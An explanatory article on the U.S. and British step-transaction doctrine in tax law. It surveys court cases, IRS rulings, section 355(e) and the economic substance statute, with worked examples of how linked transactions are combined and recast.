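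It is also unclear whose intention counts. Jeffrey Kwall and Kristina Maynard, in another article that Grossberg discusses, objected that the court had changed King's tax because of Minute Maid's later actions. Nothing showed that King knew about the merger plan when it sold its stock. The change favored King, but another seller might owe more tax because of a buyer's plans it knew nothing about. The government lost on both sides of the deal, because Minute Maid had already obtained a ruling that treated its acquisition as an ordinary purchase and gave it the higher values for Tenco's assets, while King now paid tax as if there had been a reorganization.

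Some courts have since required more proof. The Tax Adviser cites a 2004 decision that required an agreement or understanding between the parties to bring about the result. In *Weikel* (1986), the Tax Court declined to combine the creation of a company with the later exchange of its shares for shares of a publicly held company. Talks about the exchange were still going on when the taxpayer created the company, and it wasn't clear that he had created it for that purpose.

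### Two sets of McDonald's franchisees

In the 1970s McDonald's bought out two groups of franchise owners with its own stock, and both groups sold nearly all of the stock within months. The courts treated the buyout and the stock sale as one transaction in one case but not in the other.

The tax question was the same in both. An acquisition counts as a reorganization only if the sellers keep a continuing interest in the business, which they can do by holding the buyer's shares. If a court treats the later sale of those shares as part of the acquisition, the sellers have in effect received cash, and there is no reorganization.

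In the earlier deal, according to Grossberg, a group of owners known as Garb-Stern had fallen out with McDonald's and wanted cash for its restaurants. McDonald's wanted to pay entirely in stock, because only then could it use a favorable accounting method. On April 1, 1973, the group's companies merged into McDonald's in return for 361,235 unregistered shares. The owners could not freely sell these shares to the public until McDonald's registered them with the securities regulator, so the group bargained for the right to take part in a registration planned for June and in any other over the next six years. If McDonald's did not register any shares within a year, the group could force it to do so once.

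McDonald's postponed the June registration after a negative report pushed its share price down from $60 to $52. It completed a registration on October 3, and the group sold almost all its shares for more than $71 each.

In this case McDonald's, not the IRS, wanted the steps combined, so that the deal would count as a cash purchase of the restaurants. Its subsidiaries could then use the purchase price as their cost to calculate depreciation. The IRS said there had been a reorganization and demanded more tax, including $14,940 from the first of the 27 subsidiaries in *McDonald's of Zion v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, 1981). The Tax Court ruled for the IRS, but the Seventh Circuit reversed in 1982 in *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois*, holding that the steps met all three tests.

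The group had wanted cash throughout and stayed determined to sell even as the price fell, so cash was the intended end result. It would not have agreed to the merger without the right to sell, so the steps were interdependent. The binding-commitment test should have been harder to meet, because the owners were free to keep their shares indefinitely. The judges got around this by reasoning that a prompt sale was "extremely likely", since the group would lose its right to force a registration if it didn't use it. This reasoning relies on a prediction instead of a legal duty, which makes the strictest test hard to distinguish from the others.

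The later case, *Penrod v. Commissioner*, came before the Tax Court in 1987. Jack Penrod and his relatives ran a very successful group of McDonald's restaurants in Florida. According to the opinion, reproduced by Tax Notes, McDonald's made the first approach when its president told Penrod in February 1975 that he wanted to acquire the restaurants. The family took unregistered McDonald's stock that May, also with registration rights, and sold nearly all of it in January 1976.

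This time the IRS argued for combining the steps, so that the family would owe tax on the acquisition itself, but it lost. The Tax Court found that the Penrods had meant to keep their shares when they received them, and changed their minds later because Jack Penrod needed money to expand Wuv's, a fast-food chain he had started.

Garb-Stern sold after about six months and the Penrods after about eight, and both had unregistered shares and a way to get them registered. The cases differed in what the owners had wanted before the deal and in why they sold. Garb-Stern had asked for cash, settled for stock because of the buyer's accounting, and sold at the first real opportunity. The Penrods sold for a reason that arose after the acquisition. These differences make the outcomes consistent, but they also mean that the Penrod result depended on whether the judge believed the family's account of its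 plans.

The Treasury changed the underlying rule in 1998. A merger now generally still qualifies as a reorganization if a seller later disposes of the buyer's shares to an unrelated party, so neither dispute would arise in the same form today.

### The British preordained series

British judges developed a fourth formulation, which combines certainty with purpose. In *W. T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981), a farming company had made a taxable gain and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It bought shares in another company and made that company two loans, on terms that let it raise the interest on one by lowering the interest on the other. The first loan rose in value and the shares fell. The scheme was meant to make the gain on the loan exempt and the loss on the shares deductible, although the farming company had lost nothing overall except the fees.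 The House of Lords, then the highest British court, accepted that the documents were genuine but looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss.

In 1984, *Furniss v Dawson* extended this approach to a sale that had a real commercial purpose. The Dawson family had found a buyer for its clothing companies. The family exchanged its shares for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which sold the businesses to the buyer the same day. A share exchange did not trigger immediate tax, so the family hoped to postpone tax on its gain. Lord Brightman held that a court could disregard an inserted step if the steps formed a preordained series and the inserted step had no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax. The use of the Isle of Man company met both conditions, so the Lords taxed the Dawsons as if they had sold directly to the buyer.

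The word "preordained" left open how certain the later steps had to be. In *Craven v White* (1988), another family exchanged its shares in a retail business for shares in an Isle of Man company while still negotiating with more than one possible partner. A sale followed within weeks. The Lords refused, by three votes to two, to treat the exchange and the sale as one transaction. Lord Oliver wrote that steps could be combined only if, at the time of the inserted step, there was no practical likelihood that the planned events would fail to happen. The exchange did not meet that test because the family did not yet know whether it would have a buyer.

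The parties therefore don't need to be legally bound, as *Gordon* required, but hoping for a result is not enough. Parties may respond by deliberately leaving a little uncertainty in the plan. The Lords addressed this in a 2004 case about the insurer Scottish Provident, whose scheme included a small real risk that one step would not go ahead. They held that a court should consider such a scheme as the parties intended it to work. By then British judges had come to describe *Ramsay* mainly as a way of reading tax statutes in light of their purpose, and less as a separate doctrine.

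### One sequence under four tests

Suppose Nora runs a campsite on land that cost her $10,000 and is now worth $100,000. On March 1 she transfers the land to a new company for all of its shares. She owes no tax on the transfer if she controls at least 80 percent of the company immediately afterward. On March 20 she sells half of the shares to a hotel chain for $50,000. She and the chain had settled on the price in February, but both remained free to back out until they signed the sale. Nora had been meaning for years to put the campsite into a company, in case an injured camper sued her.

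If the steps are separate, she has a taxable gain of $45,000, which is the $50,000 price minus half of her original cost. If they are one transaction, she owned only half of the company at the end of it, so the exemption does not apply and her whole gain of $90,000 is taxable.

| Test | What the court asks about Nora | Likely answer | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | On March 1, did she have a legal duty to sell the shares? | No, so the steps stay separate | A signed sale contract in February |
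| Mutual interdependence | Would forming the company have been pointless without the sale? | No, because it also protected her from lawsuits, so the steps stay separate | No use for the company except the sale |
| End result | Did she intend from the start that the chain would own half? | Yes, so the court combines the steps | Evidence that on March 1 she had not decided whether to sell |
| Preordained series (British) | Was the sale practically certain on March 1, and did forming the company serve only to avoid tax? | The sale was close to certain, but the company had a business purpose, so the steps stay separate | No reason for the company except tax |

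Only the end-result test doubles her taxable gain, and it does so although she would have set up the company anyway.

### Elapsed time

The nineteen days between Nora's two steps do not settle any of the answers, because time is evidence of what the parties were planning and courts have drawn very different conclusions from the gaps between steps. Grossberg mentions one court that combined steps five years apart and another that refused to combine steps thirty minutes apart. Hobbet adds a 1952 Supreme Court case in which a shareholder paid a judgment against a company four years after the company had liquidated. The Court treated the payment as part of the liquidation when deciding what kind of loss he had suffered.

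In *Heintz*, a Tax Court case from 1955, the owners of a wartime manufacturer sold their shares for $5.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in preferred stock. They signed on March 4, 1946, and the buyer merged with the company on March 6. Both companies had approved the merger before the sale agreement existed. The Tax Court still treated the sale and the merger as separate, whereas in *King* the Court of Claims combined two steps that were almost eight months apart.

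A short gap between steps makes it easier to infer that the parties already had the later step in mind. A longer gap allows more time for something else to explain that step, as Penrod's new restaurants did. What happened during the gap can therefore matter more than its length. A subsidiary that spent a year selling to its own customers is better evidence of a separate step than one that spent the year waiting for a merger. Wood's *Step Transaction Missteps* reports that clients and advisers are unhappy that nobody can tell them how long to wait, and that courts now tend to look more at intent and less at timing.

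The length of the gap can also affect which test a court applies. The court in *Gordon* insisted on a binding commitment partly because the delay was almost two years, while the court in *Redding* did not require one, partly because the delay was only a few weeks. Parties who wait longer may thus face an easier test and have better evidence.

### Choosing among the tests

Nora's lawyer would need to know which test the court would apply, but has no reliable way to find out. Rosenberg made this criticism in 1988, and later decisions have not resolved the problem. Judges also disagree about which test is broadest. Grossberg notes that the Tax Court treated the end-result test as the broadest in *Penrod*, but called the interdependence test the most permissive in a 2011 case about tax shelters built on Brazilian debts.

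Judges have also confused the step-transaction doctrine with the economic substance doctrine, under which a court asks whether a transaction really changed the taxpayer's position apart from tax. In *GSS Holdings v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit set aside a ruling against a company that had claimed a tax loss, because the trial court had mixed the two doctrines and applied neither properly. A court has to know which steps make up the transaction before it can judge whether the transaction had any substance, because a step that looks empty by itself may be part of a larger deal that has substance.

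Hobbet partly defends the courts. The tax code describes different kinds of event, and a judge has to fit the facts to a particular word. A "reorganization" normally takes many steps, so a loose connection may be enough to hold them together. A "distribution" or a "sale" is normally a single event, so judges are less willing to combine several steps into one. This explains why the Supreme Court was strict in *Gordon*, where the outcome depended on the phrase "the distribution". It also suggests that no single test would suit every statute. Hobbet is more critical of using the end result as a test. Every court has to identify the result once it has combined the steps, so the result "hardly serves as a reason" for combining them.

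Others have wanted to abolish the end result test. In 1994, Stephen Bowen proposed that courts should combine steps only if a binding commitment or economic compulsion, such as a threatened foreclosure, tied them together. He relied partly on a 1975 IRS ruling about a company that had spun off a subsidiary under a government order. The subsidiary's new shareholders immediately voted to merge it into another company. The IRS treated the spin-off and the merger as separate because the shareholders could have voted no. Levine and Haxton's *'The End Result Test' Revisited, Part 1* examines how the IRS and the Treasury have responded to arguments for sharply curtailing, or even prohibiting, the test in corporate stock transactions, and describes an official approach that keeps changing.

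Grossberg thinks compulsion is too narrow a standard. The Garb-Stern owners, for example, were not compelled to sell their shares, but they would not have merged without the chance to sell. Grossberg would replace all three tests with two objective ones. For unrelated parties, a court would ask whether a reasonable outsider would understand their documents and conduct to show a shared intention to combine the steps. The court could also consider past dealings. If two companies had always followed one kind of deal with another, it could infer that they meant to do so again.

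For related parties, a court would ignore intention, which they can too easily hide. It would ask whether unrelated businesses under similar constraints would have gone through the same steps. If not, the parties could still avoid having the steps combined by showing that each step had substantial economic effects, especially on their dealings with outsiders, or that they had run their businesses for a significant time before the last step. The court could also apply this stricter test to unrelated parties, to guard against deals where one side is indifferent to tax. A pension fund that pays no tax, for example, has little reason to object to a strange structure that saves its partner money. Before the test applied to unrelated parties, the government would have to show that the structure's main purpose was to reduce or avoid income tax, and that the combined steps would have brought one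 side significantly more income before tax and the other at least nearly as much.

Under these tests, courts would rely less on guesses about intent, and Grossberg is probably right that this would make outcomes easier to predict. But the comparison with unrelated businesses would be hard to apply to a spin-off. A company that distributes a subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders isn't bargaining with anyone, so there is no deal between strangers to compare it with. A court would have to rely on what the two companies did afterward, and on whether customers, lenders and employees had any reason to treat them as separate.

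## How combined steps are recast, and when courts leave them alone

A recast is the transaction that a court taxes in place of the steps it has combined. In Nora's case, the obvious recast was that she had put her land into a company that she and the hotel chain each half owned. Other sequences of steps allow several recasts, or none that resembles what the parties did.

### Ways to recast a series of steps

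In the simplest recast, a court ignores a step that did nothing. Silverman (2014), in *Recent Developments in the Step Transaction Doctrine*, describes a 2007 case about the food company Heinz. In 1994 a Heinz subsidiary borrowed money and bought 3.5 million Heinz shares from the public for $130 million. In January 1995 it transferred 95 percent of them to Heinz in exchange for a note, and in May it sold the other 175,000 to an outside investor for about $7 million. Heinz treated the January exchange as a dividend and argued that the cost of all 3.5 million shares therefore shifted to the last 175,000, creating a $124 million loss on their sale. The subsidiary had actually paid about $37 a share and sold at $39.80.

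The court found that the subsidiary had bought the shares only to create the loss. It ignored the subsidiary's ownership, treated Heinz as having bought its own shares directly from the public, and disallowed the loss. The court also called the transaction a sham, a separate ground for the same result. According to Sancilio (2016), courts use the economic substance doctrine to ignore an empty transaction, and the step-transaction doctrine to deny separate tax significance to the parts of a larger one. This distinction matters little when the empty transaction is part of a series, as it was for Heinz.

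A court can also merge two real steps into one, as the Court of Claims did in *King* when it treated a share purchase and a later merger as a single reorganization. Hobbet describes two less common recasts. One splits a single event in two. When a railroad leased out its line and had the tenant pay the railroad's shareholders directly, the Supreme Court treated each payment as rent to the railroad followed by a dividend. The other changes the order of events. In the 1945 apartment building case, the Supreme Court treated the sale as if it had come before the company's liquidation.

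Both of these recasts include an event that did not happen. The railroad never received the rent, and the company had handed the building to its owners before the sale. Such recasts are harder to justify than one that only leaves out an empty step.

### Three IRS rulings on similar acquisitions

A revenue ruling is the IRS's published view of how tax law applies to a stated set of facts. Three of these rulings concern nearly the same deal. A buyer forms a shell subsidiary and merges it into a target company, which survives as the buyer's subsidiary. The buyer then absorbs the target through a second merger or a liquidation.

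The rulings depend on a rule about the cost of assets. Suppose a mill paid $40,000 for machinery that is now worth $100,000. Someone who buys the machinery for $100,000 can calculate depreciation from that price. If they buy the mill's shares instead, depreciation is still based on $40,000.

Buyers could once avoid this by purchasing a company's shares and then liquidating it. A board resolution reproduced by Tax Notes shows that the Kimbell-Diamond Milling Company planned to do this with a Texas mill for at most $210,000. In 1950 the Tax Court treated the two steps as a purchase of the mill's assets. Congress wrote that approach into the tax code in 1954 but replaced it in 1982 with section 338. Under that section, a company that buys at least 80 percent of another's shares within twelve months can elect to use the assets' current value. The law then treats the target as having sold all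 its assets at that value, so the target may owe tax on the gain.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 90-95* (1990), *Rev. Rul. 2001-46* (2001) and *Rev. Rul. 2008-25* (2008) apply this background to deals that differ in how the buyer pays and how it absorbs the target.

| Ruling | Payment to the target's shareholders | How the buyer absorbs the target | Recast | Tax on those shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
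| 90-95 | All cash | Merger | Share purchase, then a separate liquidation | On their whole gain |
| 2001-46 | 70 percent stock in the buyer, 30 percent cash | Merger | One merger of the target into the buyer | None for now on the stock they receive |
| 2008-25 | 90 percent stock in the buyer, 10 percent cash | Liquidation | Share purchase, then a separate liquidation | On their whole gain |

In the all-cash deal of 1990, the IRS ignored the shell, which had done nothing except carry out the purchase. But it did not combine the share purchase with the merger that followed, even though the buyer had planned both and the steps were closely interdependent. State law barred the buyer from owning the target's shares, so the purchase would have been useless without that merger. The IRS kept the steps separate because together they would have been a purchase of assets, which would have let the buyer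 use the assets' current value without making the election that Congress required.

In the 2001 ruling, the first merger did not qualify as a reorganization by itself. Such a merger qualifies only if the buyer acquires control of the target, generally 80 percent, in exchange for its own voting stock, and this buyer paid 30 percent in cash. A direct merger of the target into the buyer could qualify with that much cash. Combining the steps also did not let anyone avoid section 338, because the buyer in a reorganization keeps using the target's old cost for the assets. The IRS therefore combined them, citing *King*.

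That recast meant the buyer could no longer make the section 338 election. A later IRS regulation, *Effect of Elections in Certain Multi-Step Transactions* (2006), lets the parties to some of these deals make a valid election to have the share purchase treated separately for all federal tax purposes, even if the combined steps would have been a reorganization.

In the 2008 ruling, the most complicated, one person owns a target with $150 million in assets and $50 million in debts (the IRS uses unspecified units, read here as millions). He receives $90 million of the buyer's voting stock and $10 million in cash. The first merger would have qualified as a reorganization if the deal had ended there. But the target must still hold substantially all of its property after that type of reorganization, and the planned liquidation left it with none.

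The IRS next considered whether the whole deal could qualify as a direct acquisition of the target's assets. In that type of acquisition, the buyer must normally pay entirely in voting stock, and any debts it takes over are ignored. If it also pays some cash, it must acquire at least 80 percent of the assets for voting stock, and the debts then count as cash. This buyer had paid $10 million in cash and taken over $50 million of debt, which together came to 40 percent of the $150 million in assets, so the deal failed the test. It also did not qualify as a merger of the target into the buyer, because the target had liquidated instead of merging.

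Since the combined steps were not a reorganization, they amounted to a taxable purchase of assets. Section 338 does not allow a share purchase to be taxed that way without an election, so the IRS separated the steps again, into a share purchase and a liquidation. As The Tax Adviser explains, the target owed no tax on its assets and the buyer kept using their old cost. But the IRS did not restore the share purchase's original treatment as a reorganization. Bloomberg Law's *Did IRS Misuse `Step' Doctrine in Revenue Ruling 2008-25?* points out that this made the former owner taxable, although most of what he received was stock.

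In these rulings, the IRS consistently combines the steps if the result is a reorganization, and keeps them apart if the result would be a purchase of assets that bypasses section 338. The outcome still depends heavily on form. The Tax Adviser's *Characterizing multistep transactions* (2020) compares the 2001 and 2008 deals and finds that the parties' economic and legal positions were the same in both, before and after. The tax differed because one target merged into its buyer and the other liquidated. The owner in the 2008 deal could also have avoided immediate tax by taking the last $10 million in stock, because the debts would then not have counted.

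### Steps that never happened

In the Second Circuit's *Grove v. Commissioner* (1973), the IRS proposed to replace two real events with two that had not happened. Philip Grove owned most of a construction company that paid no dividends because it needed cash for its projects. Starting in 1954, he regularly gave shares to his old college, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, but kept the right to any income from them for life. The college usually offered the shares to the company a year or two later, and the company bought them. The college then invested the money on the advice of Grove's investment adviser and sent Grove the income.

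The IRS treated this as a way to take money out of the company without paying tax on a dividend. It recast the steps as the company buying the shares from Grove, who then gave the cash to the college. That would have added $29,000 to his taxable income for 1963 and $25,800 for 1964.

The court refused. The IRS had conceded that the gifts were complete when Grove made them, and the Tax Court had found no agreement, even an informal one, that the college would offer the shares or that the company would buy them. The judges quoted an earlier decision, which said the step-transaction doctrine "cannot generate events which never took place" to create a tax bill. Courts have set a similar limit in pension law.

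Judge Oakes dissented. The college had offered the shares to the company every time, and a cautious treasurer was unlikely to keep stock in a risky construction company. Grove controlled the company's decision to buy. Oakes therefore saw a single payment from the company to a charity of Grove's choice, with Grove keeping the income. This recast requires less invention than the IRS's because it merges the two steps without treating the money as having passed through Grove. The majority did not have to choose between the two versions because, without an agreement, it saw no reason to connect the steps.

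### Esmark and the choice between equal routes

In the U.S. Tax Court's *Esmark, Inc., et al. v. Comm* (1988), nobody disputed that the steps belonged to one plan. Esmark owned the meat company Swift, an energy subsidiary called Vickers, and several other businesses. Its shares closed at $25.50 on April 24, 1980, but investment bankers thought its businesses, valued separately, were worth $55 to $71 a share. The board decided to dispose of the energy business and buy back about half of Esmark's shares. Mobil was the highest bidder for TransOcean, the oil company that Vickers owned.

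If Esmark had sold Vickers for cash, it would have owed tax on a gain of about $453 million. Instead, Mobil offered Esmark's public shareholders $60 a share. On October 3, Mobil completed its purchase of 11,918,333 shares, more than half of Esmark's stock, and later that day traded them to Esmark for 97.5 percent of Vickers. Under the law at the time, a company that met certain conditions could use a subsidiary's stock to buy back its own shares without owing tax on the gain.

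The IRS recast the deal as a sale of Vickers to Mobil for cash, which Esmark then used to buy back its own shares. The Tax Court found that tax was Esmark's main reason for choosing the exchange, but still ruled for Esmark. Judge Cohen wrote that the IRS's version "does not simply combine steps; it invents new ones". Esmark had never received Mobil's cash or bought shares from the public.

Cohen also compared the routes open to Esmark. It could have sold Vickers and used the cash to buy back shares, as in the IRS's version. It could have exchanged Vickers stock with its own shareholders, who could then have sold the stock to Mobil. The third route was the one it took. Each route took two steps and left everyone in the same position, so Esmark was free to choose the one with the least tax. But a step does not count, according to a 2001 appeals court decision that Silverman quotes, if the taxpayer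 could have reached its goal more directly and added the step only to avoid U.S. tax.

The steps also had lasting effects of their own. Thousands of public shareholders had sold their shares. Esmark's outstanding shares fell from about 20.3 million the year before to about 10.1 million afterward, and it no longer had an energy business. Mobil owned the Esmark shares for less than a day, while the Heinz subsidiary owned its shares for months, yet only Mobil's ownership counted. Mobil's purchase had permanently changed who owned Esmark, whereas the Heinz subsidiary's purchase had achieved nothing except the tax loss that Heinz could not have achieved by buying the shares itself.

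These effects may have mattered more than the objection to invented steps. In *Idol*, an earlier case, the sole owner of a company sold some of his shares to a buyer who wanted part of the business, and the company then gave the buyer that part in exchange for those shares. The Tax Court recast this as a sale by the company followed by a dividend to the owner, which is close to what the IRS wanted in *Esmark*. Cohen distinguished *Idol* because its owner still held 100 percent of the company afterward, and nothing had really changed apart from the sale of the assets. A court is therefore more willing to replace real steps with invented ones when the real steps had little effect beyond saving tax.

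Cohen conceded that there was no economic difference between Esmark's version and the IRS's. Congress had made the tax depend on form, and by the time of the decision it had repealed the rule that Esmark used. In 1986 Congress exempted a deal structured like Esmark's, in which the company Brunswick accepted $425 million for a subsidiary after turning down $450 million in cash from the same bidder. According to Wood and Daher (2004), the Seventh Circuit affirmed *Esmark* in 1989, but some other decisions have criticized it.

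### Taxpayers who disown their own form

The IRS can ask a court to look past a transaction's form more easily than the taxpayer who chose that form can. Taxpayers sometimes succeed, as King did, but the Supreme Court held in 1974 that they generally must accept the tax results of the form they chose. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Estate of Durkin v. Commissioner* (1992), shareholders had bought property cheaply from their company and sold their shares to the remaining shareholder. They wanted the court to treat this as the company buying back their shares, but it held them to what they had done, and they owed tax on a dividend.

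One reason for this limit is that a taxpayer could otherwise profit twice. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Explains When a Taxpayer Can Assert Substance Over Form* gives the example of a seller who agrees to a structure that saves the buyer tax, charges a higher price in return, and then disowns the structure on their own tax return.

The Tax Court allowed an exception in *Complex Media, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2021). A new company acquired a magazine and website business from a partnership in exchange for 4,999,000 shares. It had already agreed to buy back 1,875,000 of those shares immediately for $3 million, mostly in cash, so that the partnership could pay off a departing partner. The company later argued that the $3 million was part of the price of the business, which would let it deduct another $200,000 a year. The IRS wanted to hold the company to the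 form it had chosen.

The court said that a taxpayer cannot escape the form it chose just by pointing to another route with a better tax result. But the parties had chosen this form to protect the remaining partners from the consequences of the buyout, not for a tax benefit that conflicted with the company's deductions, so the court let the company argue for a recast. The repurchased shares had no economic substance, and the company's first stock certificate to the partnership had already left them out. The court ignored them and treated the $3 million as part of the price. The partnership had a taxable gain on the transfer.

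### What a recast can restore

None of these recasts reversed a merger or returned any shares. Hobbet describes them as a special kind of reality that exists only in tax law. If the IRS had won against Grove, the college would have kept its money and the company its shares, and Grove would have owed a little over $13,000 more for each year. A tax bill is only an amount of money, so a court can recompute it years later and correct a mistaken recast with a refund.

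A duty to do something is harder to restore. Suppose the employer with sixty workers splits into two companies to avoid keeping a nurse on site, and three years later a court decides to treat them as one. The court can order them to hire a nurse and perhaps fine them for the three years without one, but it cannot provide the care that an injured worker needed during those years. A recast therefore works best when the earlier position can be restored on paper. A rule that protects people from physical harm may need to take effect before the companies complete their steps.

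## Anti-avoidance rules written into statute

A court recasts a transaction afterward, but a legislature can announce in advance when the law will combine two steps and can add a penalty for trying to keep them apart. Congress has enacted a narrow rule for spin-offs that lead to an acquisition and a broad standard for transactions without economic substance. Canada's general anti-avoidance rule denies a tax benefit if the transaction behind it defeats the purpose of the law, without listing forbidden schemes.

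### Spin-offs that lead to an acquisition

The narrow rule goes back to a 1960 bank merger in North Carolina. American Commercial Bank wanted to merge with a national bank, but it also ran an insurance business, which banking law did not allow the merged bank to keep. American moved the insurance business into a new company, distributed that company's shares to its own shareholders, and then merged. The IRS argued that a company could not spin off one business untaxed and immediately merge the rest into another company. In *Commissioner v. Morris Trust* (1966), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected that argument.

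The decision gave companies a way to dispose of part of a business without a taxable sale. A food company with a buyer for its cereal brands could spin off everything else and then merge the company that still owned the brands into the buyer, in return for the buyer's shares. By the 1990s some sellers also borrowed heavily beforehand, kept the cash in the business they retained, and left the buyer with the debt, which came very close to selling the brands for cash.

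Congress responded in 1997 with section 355(e) of the tax code. A Treasury decision reproduced by Tax Notes quotes the Senate report's explanation that a spin-off bringing in new owners "more closely resembles a corporate level disposition" of the part they acquire. Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 355*, the rule applies if a spin-off is part of "a plan (or series of related transactions)" through which one or more persons acquire at least 50 percent of either company. The company that made the spin-off then owes tax as if it had sold the subsidiary's shares at market value, but its shareholders still owe no tax when they receive those shares.

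Silverman and Zarlenga (2007), in *Final Section 355(e) Plan Regulations*, call section 355(e) the "anti-Morris Trust provision" and note that the 50 percent threshold can be measured by votes or by value. The original Morris Trust transaction would probably fall outside the provision, because American's shareholders received about 54 percent of the merged bank and the other side acquired less than half.

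Section 355(e) is aimed at new owners. It does not apply to a plan that ends with the parent and the spun-off company in the same affiliated group, which here generally means at least 80 percent common ownership. A company that spins off a business and later takes it back is therefore not the target, however closely the two steps are connected.

### The four-year window

Few companies would admit to having a plan, so Congress added a presumption window. If someone acquires at least half of either company within two years before or after the spin-off, the law presumes that the acquisition and the spin-off were part of a single plan unless the company shows otherwise. Outside that period the presumption disappears, but the rule still applies if the two were part of a plan, even one that took three years to carry out.

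The statute does not define "plan", and the IRS did not settle on final regulations until 2005. Its 2001 proposals relied on all the facts and circumstances. As the IRS later described them, they listed factors for and against finding a plan, along with six safe harbors, which are sets of facts that the agency would not challenge. A temporary rule of 2002, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Recognition of gain on certain distributions of stock or securities*, was much easier on companies. It generally treated a later acquisition as part of a plan only if there had been dealings about that acquisition, or a similar one, during the two years before the spin-off. If nobody had discussed an acquisition by then, the company could hardly have made the spin-off to bring it about.

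The final regulations, section 1.355-7, took effect on April 19, 2005, and kept this approach (IRS, 2005). The dealings that count are an agreement, understanding, arrangement or "substantial negotiations". Substantial negotiations generally means that senior people on both sides discussed significant economic terms, such as the price. Public offerings of shares have separate rules.

The final regulations contain nine safe harbors. One protects an acquisition more than six months after a spin-off if the spin-off had a business purpose other than the acquisition and the parties had no dealings about the acquisition from a year before the spin-off until six months after it. Another applies if there was no agreement on the day of the spin-off and no dealings during the following year. Others cover shares that employees receive as pay and most ordinary trading in listed shares.

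Suppose a grocery chain spins off its bakery on June 1, 2022. The bakery's shares are worth $500 million and cost the chain $100 million, leaving an untaxed gain of $400 million. The window runs from June 1, 2020, to the end of May 2024. In March 2022, the chain's finance director negotiated with a flour company over a price for the bakery, without reaching agreement. On February 1, 2023, eight months after the spin-off, the flour company buys 60 percent of the bakery. The law presumes that the spin-off and the purchase were part of a plan, and the chain can't use its best defenses because of the March talks. Unless it can show from other facts that it had unrelated reasons for the spin-off, it owes the 21 percent corporate tax on its gain, which is $84 million.

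Suppose the flour company gave up after the March talks, came back in January 2024, and bought its 60 percent on September 1, 2024. The purchase is three months outside the window, so the law does not presume a plan. The chain also qualifies for a safe harbor and owes nothing, because it had no agreement with the flour company on the day of the spin-off and did not negotiate with it during the next year. But if the two had signed a contract in May 2022 and postponed the purchase until September 2024, the chain would still owe the $84 million, because the contract would prove the plan.

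If the chain and the flour company had never discussed an acquisition before June 1, 2022, the flour company could normally buy the whole bakery that August without triggering the tax. The purchase would fall well inside the four-year window, but under the regulations it would not count as part of a plan. Section 355(e) therefore leaves quite a lot of room for deals that arise later, but applying it depends on honest records of who talked to whom.

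Congress was stricter about waiting in section 355(d), which applies when someone holds at least half of either company after the spin-off through shares purchased during the previous five years. The five-year period stops running while an option, a short sale or another arrangement substantially reduces the holder's risk of loss, so an investor cannot wait out the period while protected against a fall in the shares' value. The section also treats people who act under a common plan as one person, so three investors who coordinate their purchases cannot avoid the rule by each staying below 50 percent.

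### The withdrawn proposals of 2025

In January 2025 the Treasury and the IRS proposed to tighten the wider rules on spin-offs. Miller & Chevalier's *Treasury and IRS Withdraw Controversial Spin-off Guidance* (2025) traces the proposals to two IRS documents from 2024. The proposals would have set stricter standards for a parent that keeps some of its subsidiary's shares, or uses the subsidiary's shares or cash to pay its own creditors. They would also have required companies to document their plans for a spin-off. Hogan Lovells' *Proposed spin-off regulations withdrawn after enduring a barrage of bar association bullets* adds that they would have significantly restricted spin-offs carried out in several stages.

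A companion proposal would have required companies to file a new form, Form 7216, for several years after a spin-off. EY (2025) gives the period as up to seven years from the first distribution, while Current Federal Tax Developments' *IRS Reverses Course on Corporate Reorganization Guidance* gives it as five. The proposal followed a 2019 report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax that said the IRS needed a strategy for checking whether corporate mergers and acquisitions complied with tax law.

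The corporate tax bar objected strongly, and Hogan Lovells agreed with critics who called the substantive rules overbroad and rigid. On September 30, 2025, the IRS's *Guidance Regarding Certain Matters Relating to Nonrecognition of Gain or Loss* (2025) withdrew both proposals, citing the critical comments. The new Revenue Procedure 2025-30 largely restored the earlier practice for companies seeking advance IRS rulings on spin-offs. It also reduced the information those companies must give the agency, according to Mondaq's *Treasury and IRS Withdraw Controversial Proposed Regulations*.

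The withdrawal did not change section 355(e) or the 2005 plan regulations, but it left the IRS without the multi-year form. A presumption that covers the two years after a spin-off is useful only if the IRS learns what happened in those years. The IRS can learn of a listed company's takeover from the news, but it may discover a private company's change of owners only by auditing the right return.

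### The economic substance statute

Before 2010, federal appeals judges applying the broad standard generally looked at whether a transaction had economic effects apart from tax and whether the taxpayer had a business purpose. *Patel v. Commissioner* (Jones 2025), a unanimous Tax Court opinion, explains that they disagreed about how to combine the two. Some courts required both, some accepted either, and others weighed a longer list of factors. In 2004 a trial court suggested that judges would violate the separation of powers if they used the standard against a taxpayer who had complied with the code. A higher court overturned that decision, but the decision still helped persuade Congress to write the standard into section 7701(o).

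Under section 7701(o), a transaction has economic substance only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" and the taxpayer has a "substantial purpose" for it. Federal income tax savings count toward neither condition. A taxpayer who relies on potential profit must show that the expected pre-tax profit is substantial compared with the tax benefit. Federal Tax Procedure (2026) explains that this rule was meant to defeat arguments based on remote and unlikely profits.

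Sunil Patel's case shows how the test applies to fairly extreme facts. Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two small insurance companies to insure his own medical businesses, which deducted the premiums. The tax code taxed small insurers only on their investment income if their premiums stayed below a yearly limit of $1.2 million, later $2.2 million. The premiums could therefore reduce the medical businesses' taxable income without adding to the insurers' taxable income.

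Over four years the businesses paid these insurers just over $4.5 million. They also kept buying commercial insurance against many of the same risks, for about $68,000 to $106,000 a year. The actuary who was supposed to calculate the premiums changed them on request, and Patel's assistant asked in an email what the maximum payment was. About half of each insurer's premiums went into a pool shared with other small insurers, but much of that money came back within a year.

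The judges found that the arrangement had not meaningfully changed the Patels' position, because the money circulated among related companies and the premiums were far higher than the insurance was worth. They did not need to consider Patel's purpose, but they did, and found no substantial one apart from tax. Patel's request to pay as much as possible is hard to explain in any other way.

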